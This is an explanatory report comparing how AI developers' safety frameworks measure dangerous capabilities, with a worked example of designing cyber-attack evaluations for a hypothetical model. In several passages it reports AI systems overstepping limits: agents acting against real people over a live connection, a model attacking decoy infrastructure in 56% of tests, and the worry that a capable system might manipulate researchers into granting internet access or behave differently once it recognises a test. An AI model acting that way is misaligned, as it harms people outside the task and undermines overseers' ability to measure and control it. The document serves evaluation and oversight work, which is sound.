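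OpenAI aims for its tests to approximate the full capability that the adversary in its threat model could extract. It uses the most capable settings, the best available scaffolds, and a version of the model that almost never refuses for safety reasons. It adjusts the tests to the access it expects people to have, and would include further training if it planned to publish the weights. Someone who stole the weights could also train the model further, even if OpenAI never planned to publish them. The Code is somewhat stricter here because it names further training as an elicitation technique without tying it to publication.

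OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. It may assess an old model again after a significant change in deployment, such as publishing the weights or adding a major feature. This partly addresses the worry about product updates, but a new hacking toolkit from another company wouldn't change OpenAI's deployment. For outside tools like this, OpenAI relies on its promise to monitor elicitation techniques and reassess its evaluations when needed.

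OpenAI considers missing enablers when it assesses safeguards. It may argue that a model can't cause harm because the system's design and permissions leave it without the necessary output channels. The flaw-finding model's lack of internet access would support this argument and help to justify release, but it wouldn't lower the model's capability level.

### GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level

OpenAI first applied the Critical level in 2026. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out that level for Astra, then unreleased. On September 1, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical level.

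In the 2025 framework, one way to reach Critical is for a "tool-augmented model" to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems. The August statement mentions only "the model", which could suggest that it needs no tools. The September statement mentions tools again, saying that Astra can do this "with the right tools and access", but doesn't list them.

The tests give some idea of the conditions. OpenAI built a benchmark from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. While working on the benchmark, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it wrote an attack that escaped a browser's protections and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web page. It also combined operating system flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

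The published results reflect the access customers get through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defensive security work, rather than through the default product. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that paying ChatGPT customers would get the model within days of its launch on September 3, but only a small group of trusted testers would have its strongest cyber capabilities.

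OpenAI therefore assigned the capability to the model. As part of its August response, it restricted the tools and networks available to its more capable models, but it still gave Astra the higher level three weeks later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, states that the released model itself had reached Critical, and then describes the protections around it.

When OpenAI used prompts designed to get past the models' refusals of disallowed cyber requests, Astra refused 91.5% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. Astra was the stronger attacker, but an evaluator who scored each refusal as a failure might have concluded that it was the less capable model.

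OpenAI also separated capability from propensity. It built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and added decoy targets to see whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure. Without its production safeguards, Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of tests. Astra never did. This result didn't lower Astra's cyber level, but it supported the separate argument that Astra was safe enough to release.

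Someone who prefers to count only deployed capabilities could still accept the designation, because Daybreak Blue is a way of deploying Astra. They would find it harder to accept the same level for the default product, which has restrictions. The level also had consequences before Astra had any customers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the framework required safeguards even for internal use, and OpenAI paused work that didn't meet its new security requirements.

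In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised to revise the framework to cover training as well as deployment and to better reflect the environments in which models operate. These changes would be a sensible response to the July break-in.

### Google DeepMind's critical capability levels

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework similarly defines critical capability levels as those at which a model without mitigations could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. A content filter therefore doesn't lower the level a model reaches.

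The framework also calls for giving the model suitable scaffolding and other additions, so that evaluators assess the systems people are likely to build with it. Limiting the assessment to likely systems is useful because it would include a terminal for the flaw-finding model, since programmers routinely connect one, but probably not a $50,000 scaffold that only one customer might want. This limit is less suitable for deciding how to guard the weights, because a determined thief may build something that ordinary customers wouldn't.

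### Anthropic's attackers and their budgets

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version effective July 8) describes the people a model might help in more detail than the tests it must pass. For known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, the threshold concerns models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree. For new kinds, the threshold assumes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. A model reaches it if such a team could use the model to do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

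The team already has the enablers, money and a laboratory, so Anthropic's framework still counts the model's capability even though the model doesn't supply them. "Otherwise" refers to a world with only the best AI models of 2023. OpenAI also uses a fixed baseline, measuring help to novices against the tools of 2021.

Anthropic treats access differently when the danger is the AI system's own behaviour. Its threshold for misaligned systems covers those that people rely on heavily, that actually have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. In an isolated test environment, the flaw-finding model wouldn't meet this threshold however skilled it was, but it might if Anthropic let it help train its successor.

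The two treatments are compatible. Someone who steals a model can buy laboratory equipment for it, but the theft doesn't give the model access to Anthropic's training systems. The weakness of using actual access is that access can change quickly. Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports, which assess its models' dangers and safeguards, every three to six months, and promises an additional analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of this kind. A model could therefore use a new permission for weeks before the analysis appeared.

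Anthropic is less specific about elicitation. It says it can't yet specify in detail beforehand which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and it leaves the evidence to the Risk Reports. The first version of its policy was more rigid. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it tied capability levels to required mitigations and committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put them in place. The present approach lets evaluators adapt their tools to each model, but it makes it harder for outsiders to object when evaluators leave out an obvious tool.

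### One model called Fable and Mythos

Anthropic has released one model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards. An evaluator who tested only the released products, with their safeguards in place, could report two different levels of capability for the same model.

Under Anthropic's policy, the weapons thresholds concern what a model could help people do. Fable and Mythos are the same model, so either both should reach the thresholds or neither should. Safeguards matter at the next step, when a developer has to argue that attackers won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's recommendations apply that argument to product use and to the theft of model weights. Fable and Mythos need separate arguments about use because their users face different safeguards. One argument about theft can cover both, since a thief would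 get the same model either way.

The threshold for misaligned systems could give the two names different results. If a company let Mythos manage its servers and used Fable only to answer questions, only Mythos would have the access that the threshold requires. Under this policy, the capability to help with weapons depends only on the model, while the risk of sabotage also depends on the access it is given.

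The same issue arises with Astra, which has a single name even though its default and Daybreak Blue versions differ in what they will do for a user. In both cases, counting names is an unreliable way to count sets of dangerous capabilities.

| Text | What sets the level | Whose resources | Tools, scaffolds and further training | Refusals and other safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code (2025) | Model capability; providers may add propensities and risk estimates | Misusers in the provider's scenarios, and expected users | At least what those people would use, with state-of-the-art techniques that can include further training | Minimal when measuring capability; on when testing the safeguards |
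| OpenAI (April 2025) | What the model can do or help someone do; some Critical levels assume tools | The adversary in OpenAI's threat model, from novice to expert | Best available scaffolds; further training if OpenAI will publish the weights | Almost no refusals when measuring capability; safeguards assessed separately |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Capability that would be dangerous without mitigations | Attackers in its threat models | Additions that people are likely to build around the model | Off when measuring capability |
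| Anthropic (July 2026) | Help to specified attackers; for misaligned systems, also the access they actually have | From people with basic technical training to a team with millions of dollars | Left to evaluators and the Risk Reports | Thresholds concern ability; Risk Reports assess the risk left after mitigations |

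## How should an evaluation be designed when capability depends on enablers?

Suppose the developer of the flaw-finding model has trained a new version and wants to release it with the same three restrictions. The developer keeps its 50% threshold for breaking into servers, but this time it asks the evaluators to settle the test conditions before anyone sees a score. All the figures for this model are invented.

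### Start from the decision

Evaluators first need to know what decision the developer will use the score to make, because the same score can justify one decision and not another. Clymer and colleagues begin a safety case by describing the systems a developer wants to deploy, how it will configure them and where they will operate. In its example protocol, METR (2024) proposes separate thresholds for actions such as possessing a model's weights, using the model inside the company, deploying it for a given use, and building a more powerful version. For each action, someone has to decide what probability of catastrophe is acceptable and estimate how likely a model with a given score is to cause one.

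The developer of the flaw-finding model has to decide whether to release the restricted product without extra safeguards, how closely to guard the weights, and whether to publish them, as some security researchers have asked. It should also say in advance what it will do if the results are bad. Sharkey and colleagues argue that an evaluation may not be worth the risk it creates unless a worrying result leads to action, such as a pause in training.

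If evaluators skip this step, people argue about test conditions after the scores are in, when everyone knows which conditions suit them. A common sign that the step was skipped is a report with one headline score that different people cite for different decisions.

### List the enablers and who could supply them

The evaluators then list what might help the model break into a server, who could supply each item, and how the test will handle it.

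| Enabler | Who could supply it | In the test |
|---|---|---|
| A computer that runs the model's code | Any user, at home | Grant, in an isolated environment |
| Documentation and software from the internet | Users, thieves, or the developer in an update | Simulate with a saved copy |
| A scaffold built by an expert | Skilled attackers, or anyone once an expert publishes one | Grant |
| Further training that removes refusals | Anyone who has the weights | Grant, on a closely guarded copy |
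| Computation for long attempts | Anyone who pays for it | Grant, up to a stated budget |
| Servers to attack | Any attacker | Simulate with replicas |
| A stronger AI system that can do the whole task | Anyone with an account | Withhold |

Strictly speaking, further training produces a new model, but the evaluators include it because a thief could do it.

Computation is easy to leave off the list because every test already includes some. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model that AISI tested could complete it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Limits on tool use can also hide capability. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) measured how many tool calls models needed on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. Most models gained little after about 50 calls, but DeepSeek V4 Flash was still solving exercises after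 800. A limit of 100 calls would have made little difference to most models but hidden some of DeepSeek's successes.

Evaluators can often detect a missing enabler from the run records, because many attempts will end at the same limit or with the same failed command instead of with a wrong answer. Failure on the easiest tasks may also be a sign of a problem with the setup, since METR expects success rates on those tasks to approach 100%.

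### Grant, simulate or withhold

Evaluators should provide an enabler if someone relevant to the decision could supply it and the laboratory can contain it. If the real enabler could hurt people outside the laboratory, they should simulate it. They should withhold an enabler that nobody relevant to the decision could get, or that would do the task without the model's help.

Evaluators also have to decide how much effort to put in. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, recommends using a stand-in for the people a developer is worried about, a "bounding adversary" who is at least as dangerous. For example, a red team of 100 full-time contractors probably has more people and more skill than all the lone-wolf terrorists it stands in for. But no red team can stand in for the whole research community, which may go on improving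 a published model for years.

Shah and colleagues think putting in more effort than an attacker would is probably too conservative, and they consider the right amount an open question. A developer can at least publish its assumptions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework 75% for matching its elicitation to attackers' resources, but asked for more detail on what those resources were and how much computation the company used for further training.

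If evaluators give the model too much external help, a much weaker model or a simple script will score almost as well. If they give it too little, they may not find out until after release, when users do things with the model that it failed to do in the test.

### Enablers that are too dangerous to grant

Evaluators can't let the model attack real servers, and giving it a live internet connection is risky even when the target is simulated. In AISI's tests in July 2026, agents used such a connection to act against real people.

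The evaluators simulate the internet by saving documentation, public code and discussion forums on a laboratory machine and giving the model a tool that searches only this collection. Their software blocks and records any attempt by the model to contact anyone outside. They simulate the targets by building replica servers with invented employees, files and passwords. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* used two such simulated networks, called cyber ranges. One required a 32-step attack on a company's network, and the other a 7-step attack on an industrial control system.

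A simulation can make the task too easy. AISI says its ranges lack some security features of real networks, so when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on one, AISI concluded only that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks after someone had gained access. A closer copy of a real network can reduce this uncertainty. In another exercise, AISI ran agents in a staging environment with the same defences and detection systems as its live one. One basic commercial alerting system didn't flag any of the agents' activity, which AISI couldn't have learned from a range without defences.

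A simulation can also make the task too hard. The saved collection may lack an obscure tool that the model would have found online, and the simulation may leave out a stranger who would have answered the model's question. The model might also recognise the simulation and behave differently.

Suppose the model breaks into 55% of the replica servers when it has the simulated internet. If real defences would stop a third of those attacks, the real-world success rate would be about 37%. If the defences would stop none and the live internet would add 10 percentage points, the rate would be 65%. These estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold, so the evaluators should report both along with the 55%.

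Evaluators could narrow the range by giving the model a harmless task, such as repairing a faulty program, once with the saved collection and once with a closely supervised live connection. Similar scores would suggest that the collection is adequate, at least for that kind of work, but would not provide any information about the missing defences.

Even a well-isolated test carries some risk. Sharkey and colleagues compared eliciting dangerous capabilities to gain-of-function research, in which scientists give an organism new abilities in order to study them. They warned that a sufficiently capable system connected only to a terminal might manipulate its researchers into giving it internet access. For models much more powerful than those of the time, they proposed risk assessments before such experiments, certification for the people who run them, and controls on who learns the results.

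### Test several arrangements

The evaluators set the same task each time. They give the model the source code of a server's software, the model submits an attack, and they run the attack against a replica of the server. They keep the content filter off throughout, add enablers one at a time, and run 100 attempts with each setup.

| Arrangement | Score | Compared with the 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|
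| No tools | 5% | Below |
| Isolated code execution | 30% | Below |
| Code execution and internet access | 55% | Above |
| Code execution, internet access and an expert's scaffold | 70% | Above |
| All of these, with refusals trained away | 80% | Above |

An evaluator who tested only the first arrangement would report a nearly harmless model without knowing whether it lacked the skill or only a terminal. More attempts without tools wouldn't resolve this. Hardy and colleagues found something similar with agent benchmarks, where adding tasks couldn't make up for having too few scaffolds. Zhu and colleagues recommend declaring the range of conditions in advance, which also makes it harder to leave out inconvenient results later.

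Evaluators also have to allow for chance when a score is near the threshold. With 100 independent attempts, the 95% confidence interval for a score of 55% runs from about 45% to 65%, and with 400 it narrows to about 50% to 60%. If a developer needs to be 95% confident that a model is below a threshold, METR's protocol requires the developer to repeat the tests until the whole interval is below the threshold, with a correction for stopping early. Otherwise, the developer has to treat the model as above the threshold.

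The table also covers only five of the 16 possible combinations of code execution, internet access, the scaffold and the removal of refusals, each of which can be present or absent. The evaluators didn't test code execution with refusals trained away, which is roughly the position of a user who has bypassed the refusals and runs the code at home.

They can estimate that score from the others. Removing refusals raised the score from 70% to 80%, which is what would happen if the model had been refusing one request in eight. If it refused equally often with code execution alone, removing refusals would raise its score there from 30% to about 34% (30% ÷ 7/8). But enablers can interact, so running the test would be better.

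### Three verdicts on one table

Someone who counts only what the system can do as deployed will use the row with no tools and conclude that the model, at 5%, is well below the threshold. Someone who also counts capabilities whose enablers are missing will use the last row and conclude that the model, at 80%, is well above it. Someone who thinks capability is always relative to conditions will accept all five rows but withhold a verdict until the developer says which row its promise covers.

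The choice is easier when the developer considers its three decisions separately.

| Decision | Row to use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Release the restricted product | Isolated code execution: 30%, or about 34% without refusals | Below the threshold, before adding a margin |
| Guard the weights | All enablers: 80% | Above |
| Publish the weights | All enablers: 80%, as a minimum | Above |

The restricted product has no tools, but its users can run the model's code by hand, so the code-execution row is a better guide than the row with no tools. Users can also look things up for the model, which might raise the score towards 55%. The evaluators could measure the increase by asking a novice to pass text back and forth by hand.

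The developer should use the last row to decide how closely to guard the weights, since a thief could supply every enabler in it. The same row applies to an open release, but only as a minimum. On these figures, the developer has to protect the weights and shouldn't publish them. Whether it can release the restricted product without extra safeguards depends on the margin.

### How wide should the margin be?

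The estimate of 34% for the restricted product is 16 points below the threshold. Someone with better tools or more computation than the evaluators might close that gap.

An early study by METR (2024) suggests that 16 points could be enough. METR tested versions of GPT-4 on 195 fairly easy agent tasks. The raw model scored 5%, and the version that OpenAI had trained further and released in June 2023 scored 30% with the same simple scaffold. METR then added more tools, better prompts and a second model that chose the best of eight possible actions at each step. This raised the score to 38%, an 8-point gain that was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to improve dramatically on a model that has already been trained well to act as an agent by its developer. But METR had tried only a limited set of techniques, and it expected that substantial improvement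 was still possible.

Results from 2026 suggest a wider margin for cyberattacks. AISI had previously estimated the length of cyber tasks that models could complete 80% of the time, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. When AISI raised the limit to 50 million, its estimate for the most advanced models rose from about 2 hours to 14. This is close to a direct measurement of how far later elicitation can exceed a first evaluation, although AISI changed only the amount of computation. The higher limit also helped newer models more than older ones, so a margin based on last year's model may be too small for this year's.

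Attackers could easily afford the extra computation. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), a study by AISI with the security company Irregular, found that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average run at the higher limit cost about $10. On AISI's simulated networks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau.

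But extra computation doesn't always help. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that a much larger token budget brought negligible gains for one model on Cybench. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, AISI found that every model plateaued within its usual budget. AISI suggests that computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running an attack to see whether it succeeds.

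The appropriate margin also depends on the target. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) found that attackers with small computing budgets could improve an agent substantially, particularly in environments where earlier attempts leave no lasting effects. An evaluation might therefore use a smaller margin for a server that locks attackers out after three failed attempts than for one that allows unlimited retries.

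AISI found that success rates on its cyber tasks rise roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points. If a model scores s₀ with a budget of T₀ and gains g points per doubling, its expected score with a budget of T is

s₀ + g × log₂(T/T₀).

Suppose the estimate of 34% assumes 2 million tokens per attempt, and each doubling adds 3 points. Fifty million tokens is about 4.6 doublings higher, so the expected score is about 48%, just below the threshold. At 100 million tokens, it is about 51%. In an AISI illustration, a model's score rises from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million. If the flaw-finding model gained the same 25 points, it would reach 59%. The developer therefore needs to measure g for this model before relying on a 16-point margin.

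If evaluators leave out the margin, the results may reveal the omission. AISI points out that a score that was still rising when the test stopped is only a lower bound. It is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether more computation still lets a model complete harder tasks.

Irregular proposes another guide, the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose 100 attempts at $2 each produce 2 successes, 100 at $10 produce 25, and 100 at $60 produce 30. The costs per success are $100, $40 and $200. The cost per success is lowest with the $10 budget, and AISI suggests looking for this low point to avoid overspending. But an attacker who expects to make $1 million from a single break-in would willingly pay $200, so evaluators estimating what that attacker could do should use the 30% success rate from the $60 budget.

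Percentage points are an awkward unit for a margin, because a 10-point gain may be much harder to achieve from 85% than from 40%. METR's protocol instead groups tasks into levels, each with tasks four times as long as those in the level before. It sums the model's success rates across levels to get L, then converts L into a task length in hours, H = 4ᴸ/60. A rise of 0.5 in L always doubles H. A developer could then promise that its model would stay below the threshold even if H doubled. METR acknowledges that it hadn't confirmed by experiment that this scale rises smoothly as models get more computation.

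A wide margin is less burdensome if developers respond to crossing it with better tests before they add safeguards. METR recommends setting cautious thresholds at first and often responding to a high score by pausing to develop more thorough evaluations. For the flaw-finding model, a score of 30% could trigger a month of further testing, and a score of 50% could trigger the stronger safeguards. However, METR recognises that a developer under pressure could design the new tests to get the result it wants.

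### Report every score with its conditions

*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) gives an extreme example of a misleading score. SecEval, a multiple-choice cybersecurity test, allowed five tokens for each answer, but the service running GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least 16. All 2,189 requests therefore returned an error message. The scoring software searched these messages for the letters A to D, occasionally found a match, and reported an accuracy of 0.3%. When the researchers raised the limit to 16, the model scored 81.4%.

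Someone who saw only the 0.3% might have concluded that GPT-5.4 knew almost nothing about security. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that if a claim about a model's capabilities leaves out how testers elicited them, it is only a claim about a testing configuration.

For each row, the evaluators should therefore report the model version, whether the filter and refusals were on, the tools and permissions, the scaffold, the number of attempts, and the limits on tokens, time and spending. They should also say which enablers they simulated. The second row of the table would become: "With the filter off, refusals intact, isolated code execution, a simple scaffold and 2 million tokens per attempt, the model broke into the replica server in 30 of 100 attempts."

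A score from a deliberately restrictive test can still be useful if the report describes the restriction. AISI kept its limit of 2.5 million tokens and a simple scaffold for some comparisons between models, but said that both led it to underestimate what the models could do. Without the limit, the success rates were too high for AISI to calculate how long a task the models could complete.

### Decide in advance when to test again

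Sharkey and colleagues recommend an audit before each expansion of a system's affordances. Expansions include giving more people access, connecting new tools or interfaces, changing the scaffold or guardrails, and letting the system learn from live interactions. An audit would include a risk assessment, scenario planning, and evaluations. They also recommend deploying in stages, starting for example with trusted researchers.

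This could be expensive. Sharkey and colleagues say their framework puts safety ahead of cost and political viability, although they believe developers and governments could and should adopt all of it. METR designed its protocol for a small team with a few million dollars and about a month. At $2 million each, full evaluations of 13 fortnightly updates would cost $26 million, and each would still be running when the next update was ready.

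Testing several arrangements at the start avoids much of this work. If the developer later adds a terminal to the product, the evaluators already have a score for code execution and can focus on whether the safeguards still work. Sharkey and colleagues would also audit weaker systems less, so a minor update to a weaker system wouldn't need a month of tests.

For the flaw-finding model, the developer and evaluators might agree on these triggers:

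| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| The developer adds a terminal | Use the code-execution score, and test the safeguards with the terminal connected |
| The developer lets the model run code without asking the user | Test how often it goes beyond its instructions |
| The developer adds internet access | Treat the product as above the threshold, and add the stronger safeguards first |
| Another company publishes a better scaffold | Repeat the tests with that scaffold |
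| The price of computation falls by 90% | Test with the larger budgets that attackers can now afford |
| The product opens to the public after a trial with vetted customers | Test the safeguards against a wider range of attackers |
| Six months pass without any of these changes | Repeat the main tests with current public tools |

The last trigger covers gradual changes that nobody proposes or announces. Redwood Research suggests treating a changing deployment as a series of fixed periods and rerunning the evaluations as scaffolds and training methods improve. Without such triggers, a report can remain accurate about the version the evaluators tested long after users have moved on to another. One warning sign is users publicly demonstrating attacks that the report rated as beyond the model.
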